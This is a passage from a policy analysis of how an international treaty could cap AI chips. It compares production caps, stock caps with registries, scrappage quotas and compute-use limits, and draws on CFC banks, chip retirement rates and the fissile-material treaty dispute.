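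Huawei's factories are the closest thing to such a test. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes a fast-growing network of state-backed factories that evades American export controls. Outside analysts were able to describe the network, which supports the view that large factories are hard to hide. But the United States knew enough to restrict Huawei and still didn't stop the network from obtaining equipment. A treaty could have the same trouble with a known factory that inspectors can't enter.

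The claim is also about leading-edge factories making frontier chips. If a treaty bans much smaller training runs, a violator needs fewer and less advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that this would make secret factories more feasible, but they expect hidden data centres to become a problem sooner because those are smaller and harder to find.

A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, takes about 960 H100s for a month under the assumptions used earlier. Even if a B200 were no faster than an H100, 65 wafers would yield enough B200s for that run. A country would have little reason to build a secret leading-edge factory for 65 wafers when it could try to divert them from a declared one.

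Larger diversions would threaten the cap itself. One per cent of the world's advanced wafers in 2025 was about 38,000, enough for over half a million B200s at the central yields. A factory could try to pass them off as phone wafers or failed production. But turning them into B200s would take about 5.7 million stacks of HBM and access to a packaging line. Almost all HBM already goes to AI customers whom inspectors could audit. Hiding that many chips would require false records at the wafer factory, the memory supplier and the packaging plant.

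## What would a production cap do to the number of chips in service?

Even if inspectors counted every new chip, a production cap wouldn't affect the chips that already exist. The ozone treaty's caps likewise didn't cover the CFCs already inside old equipment and foam, which are known as banks. These banks are the closest thing to evidence on what happens to a stock after a treaty stops additions to it.

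### CFCs left in old equipment

In the 1970s most CFCs escaped soon after production, because companies used them in products such as spray cans and solvents. As governments restricted those uses, a growing share went into refrigerators, air conditioners and insulation, which are built to hold the chemicals in. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley et al., 2020) estimates that up to 90% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 made in the 1990s went into banks.

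Nobody can measure a bank directly, because it is spread across millions of buildings and machines. Researchers used to estimate it by subtracting all past emissions from all past production, or by adding up equipment sales and applying a leakage rate to each type. The two methods gave very different answers. The first is sensitive to errors because the bank is a small difference between two large numbers. If actual production of CFC-11 was 5% higher than reported, the estimate of the 2011 bank rises by about 50%.

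Lickley and her co-authors combined the methods. They simulated the banks many times, using a range of plausible values for production and leakage rates, and gave the most weight to the simulations that matched emissions inferred from air measurements. The banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 turned out to be larger than recent international assessments had suggested, partly because companies had probably made about 13% more CFC-11 than those assessments assumed.

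These banks noticeably delay the ozone layer's recovery. If they keep leaking at the current rate, chlorine over the Antarctic will return to its 1980 level in 2080. It would return to that level in 2074 if governments had destroyed every bank in 2020, and in 2067 if they had done so in 2000. By the figures in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, about 1.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 will leak out between 2020 and 2100. Governments could never realistically have destroyed all of it, but they could have recovered some.

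*Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) concluded that CFCs break down in the atmosphere faster than scientists had thought, so emissions must have been higher. It estimates that banks released about 66,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year between 2002 and 2012, and 54,000 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2016. The later figure was still 70% of all CFC-11 emissions, several years after legal production had stopped.

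*Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to ten chemicals and again found larger banks than the international assessments did. It estimates that total production was 9% higher than reported for CFC-12 and as much as 50% higher for one halon, though errors in the halon's assumed atmospheric lifetime could explain part of that gap.

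How long a bank of chemicals lasts depends on the product that holds it. Spray cans empty within two years, refrigeration equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its chemicals a year, and some foams lose as little as 2%. At a loss of 15% a year, half of the bank is gone in a little over four years, compared with 34 years at 2%.

The existing stock matters more for AI chips than for CFCs, because a chip keeps adding computation for as long as it stays in service. A tonne of CFC-11 can escape only once, so a slow leak delays the damage without adding to it. If an H100 delivers 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year, it delivers about 6 × 10^22 in five years and twice that in ten.

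### The stock equation

The equation that Lickley and her co-authors use for banks also works for chips. Next year's bank is whatever hasn't leaked from this year's, plus any new production that didn't escape immediately. For chips, this becomes

**next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − retirement rate) + production**

where the retirement rate is the share of installed chips that leaves service each year.

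Suppose a treaty took effect at the end of 2025, when the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, about 13.3 million of them added that year. The treaty freezes production at 13.3 million a year, and a fifth of the stock retires each year. The first year ends with

20 × 0.8 + 13.3 = 29.3 million.

The second year ends with 29.3 × 0.8 + 13.3 = 36.7 million chips. After five years there are 51 million, more than two and a half times as many as when the treaty began, even though every manufacturer has obeyed the cap.

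The stock doesn't grow forever. A fifth of a larger stock is a larger number of chips, so retirements eventually catch up with production. That happens when retirement rate × stock = production, which gives

**long-run stock = production ÷ retirement rate**

or 13.3 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 67 million. To hold the stock at 20 million from the start, the treaty would have to allow only 0.2 × 20 = 4 million new chips a year, a cut of 70%. If the treaty banned production entirely, the stock would take about three years to fall by half.

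All of these results depend heavily on the retirement rate:

| | 10% retire each year | 20% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock after 5 years, production frozen at 13.3 million | 66 million | 51 million | 38 million |
| Stock after 10 years | 94 million | 62 million | 40 million |
| Long-run stock | 133 million | 67 million | 40 million |
| Production that holds the stock at 20 million | 2 million | 4 million | 6.6 million |
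| Time for the stock to halve with no production | 6.6 years | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |

Cutting production in half, to 6.65 million chips a year, would keep the stock at about 20 million if 33% of chips were retired each year. If only 10% were retired each year, the stock would eventually more than triple, even under a cap that negotiators might think is strict.

Waiting a year to freeze production would more than double the number of chips that the same rule permits. If the world reaches 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, as Epoch AI's growth rates suggest, companies will have added about 30 million that year. If 20% of chips are retired each year, a treaty that froze production at 30 million a year would allow 117 million chips after five years and 150 million in the long run.

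The equation also assumes that chips of every age are equally likely to retire, but a company that plans to replace its servers after five years will retire few of them before then. If every chip lasts exactly five years, the stock still levels off at 67 million, but it does so by the end of 2029 because so few of the existing chips are old. Two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. If production had stopped then, all 13.3 million chips added in 2025 would still be running four years later, and all of them would retire the following year. A production ban might therefore have little visible effect for several years.

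### How long AI chips last

There is little direct evidence on retirement rates, because the industry has grown so fast that few chips are old. If the stock had tripled every year, only about 4% of chips would be more than three years old. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so no large number of H100s has yet reached the age of five.

People who argue about the life of a chip often mean different things. They may mean the number of years over which a company's accountants spread its cost, the time until it physically fails, or the time until it no longer earns enough to be worth running. A treaty's stock equation has to use how long the chip actually stays in service, which may not match any of these.

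Accounting lives are the easiest to find, since companies publish them. If a company pays $30,000 for a chip and depreciates it over six years, it records a cost of $5,000 a year. If it depreciated the chip over three years instead, it would record $10,000 a year and report lower profits at first. Alphabet and Microsoft both lengthened their depreciation schedules for servers from four years to six in their 2023 accounts. Meta went from five years to five and a half in January 2025. In the same month, Amazon shortened the schedule for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster.

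In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large technology companies of using these schedules to inflate their profits. He argued that Nvidia brings out new products every two or three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers' schedules of four to six years reflected how long they used the chips, and that A100s, released in 2020, were still heavily used.

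A depreciation schedule of five or six years implies that 17% to 20% of chips retire each year, while Burry's two or three years would imply 33% to 50%. But Burry was arguing about value, and a chip can lose most of its resale price in three years and still work for another five. The companies' schedules cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and companies have changed them several times without any sudden shift in how long the machines last. Neither side's figures are good enough to set a production cap.

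The best-known failure data come from Meta. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times and faulty high-bandwidth memory another 72 times. Over a full year, this would come to

220 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 1,490 faults,

or about 9% of the chips.

Not every fault destroys a chip, though. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers two older Meta clusters built from A100s. One had about 6.5 failures per thousand server-days, or more than two per server per year, and the other had about 2.3 per thousand server-days. Meta can't have been replacing its servers that often, so technicians must have fixed most of these faults. Physical failure probably removes fewer than 9% of chips a year while they are fairly new. Older chips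 may fail more often, but there is little public data on them.

Economic obsolescence seems likely to determine when most chips retire. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once its new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", meaning the generation that includes the H100. By January 2026, a single Blackwell model, the B300, made up most of the computing power Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI.

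But the older chips stayed in use. In November 2025 CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that the company's A100s were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, another customer immediately took them at 95% of the original price. Google's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, said the same month that Google was fully using some TPUs that were seven or eight years old.

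Intrator and Vahdat both had reasons to defend the value of old chips, so prices in 2026 are better evidence. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's deal with xAI also shows how much a developer will pay for chips that aren't new. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which opened in 2024 and has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of the newer Colossus 2. Epoch notes that this price may include a large premium.

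The 33% case looks too high for current chips. A rate between 10% and 20% fits both the failure data and the rental market better, although a fall in demand for AI could change that quickly.

### Why a cap would make chips last longer

Current retirement rates come from a market in which companies can buy as many new chips as factories can make. A production cap would limit the supply of new chips, so owners would have more reason to keep the ones they have.

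An owner should keep a chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. The purchase price doesn't matter, because the owner has already paid it. Epoch AI estimates that 15 million H100-equivalents draw about 10 gigawatts, which is roughly 0.67 kilowatts each. If cooling and the rest of the server double this, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about 11 cents of electricity an hour. Suppose space, staff and repairs bring the running cost to 25 cents an hour, and customers pay $2 an hour for the chip when it is new.

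Old chips lose value mainly because new ones offer more computing for the same money. Epoch AI says that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the rent on an old chip falls by 30% a year, it drops from $2 to 25 cents in a little under six years, which is close to the accountants' schedules. If a production cap makes new chips scarce and slows the fall to 15% a year, the rent takes almost 13 years to reach 25 cents, and the chip is worth running until then. Many chips would probably fail before that point.

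Owners would also repair chips that they would otherwise throw away. At $2 an hour, a working H100 brings in about $17,500 a year, which easily justifies replacing a failed fan or power supply. At 30 cents an hour, it brings in about $2,600, most of which goes on running costs, so a technician's time may not be worth paying for.

The same effect occurs with cars. Fuel-economy rules make new cars more expensive, which raises the value of used ones, so owners keep them longer. *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2015) found that when the value of a used car rises by 10%, owners scrap about 7% fewer of them. It estimates that this delay in scrapping cancels 13% to 16% of the fuel savings the rules would otherwise produce.

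If chip owners responded the same way, a 50% rise in the value of used chips would reduce the retirement rate from 20% to about 15%. With production frozen at 13.3 million, the long-run stock would then be about 88 million instead of 67 million. Nobody has measured this response for AI chips. It could well be stronger, because servers in data centres don't rust and professional operators can calculate what each machine earns.

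A shortage of electricity would instead encourage operators to replace old chips. Suppose a data centre has a fixed supply of 100 megawatts, enough for about 75,000 H100-equivalents under the assumptions above. If new chips need half as much power for the same speed, the operator can double its computing capacity by replacing all the old ones, because each old chip uses power that could run newer ones. This is a good reason to retire working chips today, when operators in some places can get chips more easily than power.

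Under a production cap, chips would be scarce everywhere. The operator would need 150,000 H100-equivalents of new chips to fill the site, and it would have to outbid every other buyer for them. It could also sell the old chips to someone with spare electricity, which would keep them in the world's stock, so power shortages might lead operators to relocate more old chips than they retire.

Old chips have less memory, so they run the largest models inefficiently, and manufacturers eventually stop updating the software for them. Developers would probably move them from training to inference on smaller models. This might not matter if the treaty aimed to limit only the largest training runs, although it would still free newer chips for training.

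A production cap based on today's retirement rate will probably be too loose. Suppose treaty officials want to hold the stock at 20 million chips. Since 20% of chips retire each year, they allow 4 million new ones. If the resulting scarcity reduces the retirement rate to 10%, the stock rises to 28 million in five years and eventually to 40 million. Officials could keep lowering the cap as chips last longer, but they would always be reacting to last year's figures.

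### Tying production to scrappage

A treaty could avoid predicting the retirement rate by allowing factories to make only as much computing power as owners destroy. If owners scrap 3 million H100-equivalents in a year, factories can make 3 million. If owners scrap 1 million, factories can make 1 million. In the stock equation, production then equals retirements, so the two cancel out:

**next year's stock = this year's stock − verified scrappage + an equal number of new chips = this year's stock**

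This turns a production cap into a stock cap, even though inspectors still apply the limit at the factory. The table compares it with a fixed quota of 4 million a year, starting from 20 million chips:

| Actual retirement rate | Stock after 5 years, fixed quota | Stock after 5 years, scrappage quota | New chips a year under the scrappage quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 million | 20 million | 2 million |
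| 20% | 20 million | 20 million | 4 million |
| 33% | 13 million | 20 million | 6.6 million |

The figures in the table are for a case in which owners hand in every chip they retire. If owners keep some of those retired chips, factories can't replace them, and the number in service falls.

If every new chip had to replace a destroyed one, the total couldn't rise, and inspectors wouldn't need to know whether the world had 18 million chips or 22 million. That would help because estimates of the stock are much rougher than a count at a few factories could be. This rule would also set the level of the MIRI draft's optional production cap, which is meant to leave room for replacing old chips.

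A treaty could shrink the stock by allowing less than one new chip for each one destroyed. If factories could make 0.8 H100-equivalents for every one destroyed, and owners destroyed 20% of their chips a year, the stock would fall by 4% a year and take 17 years to halve. A ratio of 0.5 would reduce it by 10% a year and halve it in under seven years.

Scrappage quotas would also weaken the incentive to keep old chips. Suppose a company can sell a new chip for $10,000 more than it costs to make, but only if it can show that someone has destroyed an equivalent one. It would pay up to $10,000 for an old chip to destroy. An owner whose H100 would earn only $5,000 more before it wore out would be better off selling it. Old chips would leave service sooner than under a fixed cap, and factories would make more new ones, but the total number of chips would stay the same.

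The European Union has used a similar rule for fishing fleets since 2003. A country can add a boat only after withdrawing boats with at least as much tonnage and engine power. In 2011 the European Court of Auditors found that tonnage and engine power didn't properly reflect how many fish a boat could catch. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty. Counting in H100-equivalents would stop owners from exchanging slow chips for the same number of fast ones, but a new chip could still have more memory and faster connections than the ones it replaced. The stock would then become more useful while its measured size stayed the same.

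When the treaty took effect, data centres and repair shops would already hold some chips that no longer worked. If owners could exchange 1 million of these for rights to produce new ones, the number of working chips would rise by 1 million, even though official records would show no net increase. To prevent this, the treaty could give credit only for chips that were working when it took effect, or that owners had declared as working at that point.

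Negotiators would also have to decide who receives the right to make a replacement. If the right goes to the owner of the scrapped chip, the five American companies that hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power would control most of the new supply. If it stays in the country where the chip was, China could make only about 400,000 H100-equivalents a year, assuming its share of about 10% gives it roughly 2 million of the 20 million and a fifth of those retire each year. A country with no AI chips could never acquire any unless it could buy the rights from someone else.

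A bigger drawback is that scrappage quotas reward fraud. Each false report of a destroyed chip lets factories make a new chip while the old one keeps running, whereas under a fixed cap of 4 million, owners gain nothing from false reports because factories still can't make any more chips. If owners faked a quarter of 4 million reported scrappings a year, the real stock would grow by 1 million chips a year while the official figure stayed at 20 million. A scrappage quota therefore works only if inspectors can confirm that each chip reported as scrapped existed and that its owner destroyed it.

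## What would a cap on installed chips require?

Enforcing a stock cap, like enforcing a scrappage quota, requires inspectors to know which chips exist. Governments would have to list the chips they already have when the treaty begins, then update the list as chips arrive, change hands or are retired. Applying the cap is then simple. A country with a limit of 1 million H100-equivalents and 940,000 on its list can install another 60,000.

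### Declaring the chips that already exist

A useful declaration would give the model, serial number and location of every chip, including spares in storage, since a boxed chip could be in use the following week. Someone also has to be responsible for each chip. It would be easier to make the operator of a data centre declare everything inside it than to assign responsibility by ownership, which can be shared. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, for example, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns the whole site to xAI for simplicity.

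How the treaty sets its limits would affect how governments are tempted to cheat. If each country gets a fixed number of chips, a government gains by declaring fewer than it has. It gains by declaring more than it has if its limit is whatever it declares on the first day. A country with 1 million chips that declares 1.2 million could add 200,000 later without its total appearing to grow.

Governments could collect declarations in stages, starting with the sites that are easiest to find. The notes to the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe a version in which data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days to declare, those with more than 10,000 would have another 30, and smaller ones would follow. But this would give owners of small clusters more time to hide them.

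### Comparing the declaration with past sales

Inspectors could work out roughly how many chips a declaration should contain:

**expected stock = chips sold − chips not yet delivered to data centres − chips scrapped**

Suppose companies have sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents when the treaty begins. Server makers and distributors report they still hold 3.5 million, and owners can show they have scrapped 200,000. Data centres should then declare 16.5 million. If they declare only 16 million, 500,000 are missing, or about a third of the number in Colossus 2.

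Public sales estimates are too rough for a gap of that size to mean much. But manufacturers have invoices and serial numbers. If the treaty required them to hand these over, inspectors could list the missing chips and the last known buyer of each.

Inspectors could also check one owner at a time, as Epoch AI has effectively done for CoreWeave, which publishes the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI used CoreWeave's capacity at the end of 2025, 850 megawatts, and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling to estimate that the company was running 781,000 H100-equivalents. It then compared this with Stargate Abilene, a large site in Texas with about 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave would have 734,000. Epoch AI also calculated that a fleet of the estimated size would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Inspectors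 would have good reason to object if CoreWeave declared 500,000, but these methods couldn't show that a declaration of 750,000 was wrong.

Public figures are less helpful for companies with many other businesses. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre sales from about 11% to 13% because the lower figure didn't fit Meta's rapidly growing capital spending. This raised Meta's estimated purchases for the year by nearly a fifth.

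### Chips without a known owner or address

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how much of the world's stock researchers can trace. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 15.7 million had a named corporate owner. This matches the combined holdings of seven American companies, by Epoch AI's estimates:

| Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million |
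| CoreWeave and xAI | 1.4 million |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.1 million |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million |

Seven declarations would therefore cover more than three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. Google has around 5 million H100-equivalents, and almost 4 million of those are its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Inspectors could compare Google's TPU declaration with Broadcom's production records.

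The 3.4 million in the last row have no named owner in the data, but most of them probably aren't hidden. Epoch AI thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group. Others belong to national AI projects in countries such as France, Canada and Singapore. Tesla has told investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, and Epoch AI also includes these under "Other" in its charts.

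Some of the remainder has been an accounting error. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that the "Other" category was about 1 million H100-equivalents too large until April 2026, because Epoch had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips. A treaty body that made the same mistake could wrongly accuse someone of hiding chips.

Smuggled chips are a more serious part of the remainder. If Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 is right, and the seven companies didn't buy any of them, smuggled chips make up about a fifth of the 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, which they use as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They are guessing, and they assume that chips with a known owner are where they should be.

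Inspectors would need to know where chips are as well as who owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover location, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had located facilities holding only 15% of the chips. That figure appears to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Most of the newly located chips had never been secret, but researchers hadn't yet catalogued the data centres that held them.

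Outside estimates would be a weak check on China's declaration. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The estimate includes chips rented abroad, which a declaration of chips located in China would leave out. If China declared 2 million chips, other governments couldn't tell from estimates like this whether the declaration was honest.

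### Inspecting the declared buildings

An inspector doesn't need to look at every chip. Suppose 1% of the chips on a country's list don't exist. If inspectors choose 300 entries at random and ask to see those chips, the chance of missing every false entry is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

Inspectors need a larger sample when false entries are rarer, but about the same sample whether the country has declared 100,000 chips or 10 million. If only one entry in 10,000 is false, they need to check about 30,000 entries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

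Inspectors can catch declared chips that don't exist by choosing serial numbers from the declaration and asking to see the chips. To find undeclared chips, they have to choose racks at random and look up the serial numbers in the declaration. Neither method finds undeclared buildings, so inspectors also need outside evidence, such as satellite images or informants.

Cameras and controls at data center exits could show whether chips leave between inspectors' visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that countries have accepted this kind of shared monitoring in nuclear weapons treaties, and concludes that inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. Getting access is the hard part because data centers also hold trade secrets and sometimes military work.

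Counting chips is still much easier than checking what they compute. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that governments couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. A cap on installed chips could therefore start sooner than a cap on compute use.

### Registering new chips and tracking transfers

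New chips are easier to register than existing ones. Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so each chip could be registered before it leaves the facility. The registry would record the chip's owner and location, and the seller and buyer would both report every later transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated such a registry highly feasible in November 2024 and estimated it could be ready in under a year. Governments have not yet set one up for a treaty.

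If such a registry had existed, it might have revealed Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors one shipment at a time. If a seller reported sending 500 chips and the buyer didn't confirm their arrival, an inspector could start asking questions within weeks. But someone would still have to visit the destination, because a dishonest buyer can confirm a delivery and then send the chips elsewhere, as American prosecutors say happened with the Supermicro servers.

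The registry would also have to record routine replacements. At the rate Meta reported for its H100s, 20 million chips would have about 1.8 million faults a year. If a third of those ended with a technician swapping the chip, there would be 600,000 replacements to record, or more than 1,600 a day. An owner could hide a few diverted chips among so many replacements, so broken chips would have to stay on the registry until someone accounted for them.

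### Checking a chip's location remotely

A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets the reply in 4 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 km, a range that includes Johor and Kuala Lumpur but not China. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer, because that would require a faster signal.

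In many cases this would be enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building. It wouldn't reveal unregistered chips. And if a registered chip stops responding, inspectors would have to check in person, because it may be broken, switched off for maintenance or running in a secret data centre with no outside connection.

Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. A treaty would need much stronger security than a demonstration, because a government that extracted a chip's secret key could have another device in the right place answer for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that H100s already have such a key, but nobody outside Nvidia can be sure how well the chip protects it. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimate that chips resistant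 to skilled government attackers would take another two to five years.

Engineers might not have to wait for new chip designs, because they could fit existing chips with tamper-proof boxes similar to those in the Pause Button paper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a version that confirms a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. Installing the boxes requires physical access to every chip, so governments would have to find the chips first.

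The United States may soon require a simpler version for its own export controls. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify the location of advanced chips and report suspected diversion, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, and in July 2026 senators were preparing to add it to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, says the bill's text rules out requiring kill switches. The law would therefore help governments find missing chips but wouldn't let them turn the chips off.

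In May, the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) announced that the Senate had passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports. A treaty could use similar rewards to find false entries in a registry, since any fraud involving thousands of chips would need the help of many technicians, drivers and accountants.

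### Confirming that retired chips are destroyed

False reports of destruction are as tempting under a cap on installed chips as under a scrappage quota, because nobody has a reason to look for a chip once it leaves the registry. Checking a random sample of reports isn't enough, because each false report that inspectors miss leaves another chip outside the cap.

Before a chip is destroyed, an inspector would have to confirm that it is the one listed in the registry. A serial number on a label is easy to copy, so if the chip still works, the inspector could have it sign a random number with its secret key, as in a location check. For a dead chip, the inspector would have to rely on the markings, seals and repair records. The owner would then shred the processor while the inspector watched, and the registry would delete the entry.

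Destroying retired chips would be manageable if it were done at a few sites. If there were 20 million chips and 10% were retired each year, owners would destroy 2 million a year, or about 5,500 a day. At eight chips per server, that is fewer than 700 servers a day worldwide. Owners who want to install replacements would have a reason to bring in their old chips promptly, because under the MIRI draft's rule those chips would still count toward the cap.

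### Gathering chips into fewer buildings

All of these checks are easier when the chips are in fewer places. A million H100-equivalents would occupy 10,000 sites in clusters of 100, but only ten sites in clusters of 100,000. Inspectors could stay at all ten sites permanently, which would also make a missing chip much easier to notice.

The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argue that, with today's chip security, gathering the chips into monitored sites is the only workable way to control them short of destroying them. That argument is about controlling what the chips do. Under a cap on installed chips, inspectors could still count scattered chips, though it would be more expensive.

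Companies with large data centres would mainly have to put up with inspectors, but smaller owners might have to move their chips into someone else's building, as they would under the MIRI draft. Many companies already work this way with rented chips. Others bought their own hardware to keep their data on the premises, and a hospital or defence contractor might find the change hard to accept.

Moving chips to large sites would also cost money. Suppose a company has 100 H100s, which cost it around $3 million and would each earn $2 an hour. It would lose about $67,000 in revenue if they were out of service for two weeks and about $440,000 if they were out for three months, before paying for transport and space in the new building. The large sites may not have enough space either, since they would need more power and cooling for the added chips.

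### Which chips to leave out

Gaming cards can also run AI models. Nvidia's RTX 4090, from 2022, has about a third of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so 10 million cards like it would count as more than 3 million H100-equivalents. Most gaming cards are in people's homes, where governments are unlikely to send inspectors. But they have much less memory than an H100 and slower connections to other chips, which makes them poor substitutes for H100s in training a large model.

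Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis for now, but warn that better methods for training over slow connections could make them more useful. A treaty could count gaming cards only when someone installs them in a data centre, as CoreWeave has done. Its 17,000 processors in 2022 included gaming-type cards as well as data-centre chips.

Old chips matter less each year. Epoch AI leaves out CoreWeave's 2022 fleet because many of its chips have probably been retired and the rest would barely affect the total. A treaty could likewise exempt chips below a certain speed. Exempting every chip made before a certain date would be riskier, because owners could forge the date, while inspectors can test a chip's speed.

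The treaty would also need a minimum cluster size. The MIRI draft covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or about 50 RTX 4090s. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest that officials might later have to lower the threshold to 8. The notes call for governments to make only a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of individual chips, since few would remain outside the declared clusters.

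Exempting clusters of fewer than 16 chips works for a limit on training runs but leaves a loophole in a stock cap. An owner with 1,600 chips could divide them into 107 clusters of 15 or fewer, and none would count. The chips would be awkward to use for one big training run but could still run models for customers. If developers learn to train models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues assume out of caution, the chips would be useful for training too. A better rule would register every data-centre chip when it is made, whatever the size of the cluster it joins, and use the 16-chip threshold only to decide which sites inspectors visit.

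### Existing stocks in the fissile material dispute

Governments might refuse to include existing chips. They have argued for more than 30 years over whether a treaty on material for nuclear weapons should cover existing stocks. In 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was supposed to negotiate it. In 1995 Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, proposed terms for the talks that left the question of existing stocks open but let countries raise it.

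The United States, Russia, Britain and France had made large stocks during the Cold War and had stopped or were stopping production for weapons. They and India wanted the treaty to cover only new material. A ban on new production would be easier to verify, because inspectors could watch a limited number of plants without finding out how much material was in each country's warheads.

Pakistan wanted the treaty to cover existing material because it believed that India had more. Stopping production alone would make the gap permanent. Several countries without nuclear weapons, including Egypt, also wanted existing stocks included, since a treaty that left stocks out would require little of the countries with the most weapons. In 2009 the conference's members agreed on a programme that included negotiations, but the conference works by consensus, so Pakistan was able to block the programme, and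 there is still no treaty.

Even an honest declaration of old stocks can be inexact. When the United States published its plutonium accounts in 1996, its records and its measured inventory differed by 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5% of the about 111 tonnes it had made or acquired. That difference would be enough for hundreds of weapons. Chips have serial numbers, so manufacturers' records should allow a more precise count, at least for recent sales.

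In a chip treaty, the United States would have the large existing stock, and China would have reasons to argue as Pakistan did. A production cap alone would leave American companies with most of the world's AI computing power. But a stock cap set at current levels would also preserve their lead, so China would probably ask for American reductions or room to catch up. A stock cap would also require China to declare its smuggled chips and reveal how many chips Huawei has made.

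Some proposals for the fissile material treaty would leave the material in weapons alone but place civilian and surplus material under inspection. A chip treaty could similarly require countries to declare their existing chips but let them keep them all. Inspectors could then tell old chips from new ones. The exempt stock would shrink as the chips wore out, whereas exempt plutonium would barely decay, since plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

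## What would a cap on compute use have to measure?

A cap on compute use would let countries keep all their chips but limit how they use them. The cap could be a per-run limit, which restricts the computation that goes into training one model, as the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP does. Or it could be an aggregate limit, which restricts all the computation a firm or country performs in a year, whatever its purpose.

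At 40% of their peak speed, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 can perform

20,000,000 × 1.25 × 10^22 = 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP a year.

That is enough for 25,000 training runs of 10^25 FLOP, and a per-run limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow all of them. The total assumes the H100's 16-bit speed and would double with 8-bit arithmetic. If only 16 million of the chips were running, the total would fall by a fifth.

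The table shows how three invented firms would fare under a limit of 10^25 FLOP per run and a limit of 10^27 FLOP a year.

| Firm | Work in one year | Per-run limit | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Breaks it | Obeys it |
| B | 200 training runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each | Obeys it | Breaks it |
| C | No training, 2 × 10^27 FLOP of inference | Obeys it | Breaks it |

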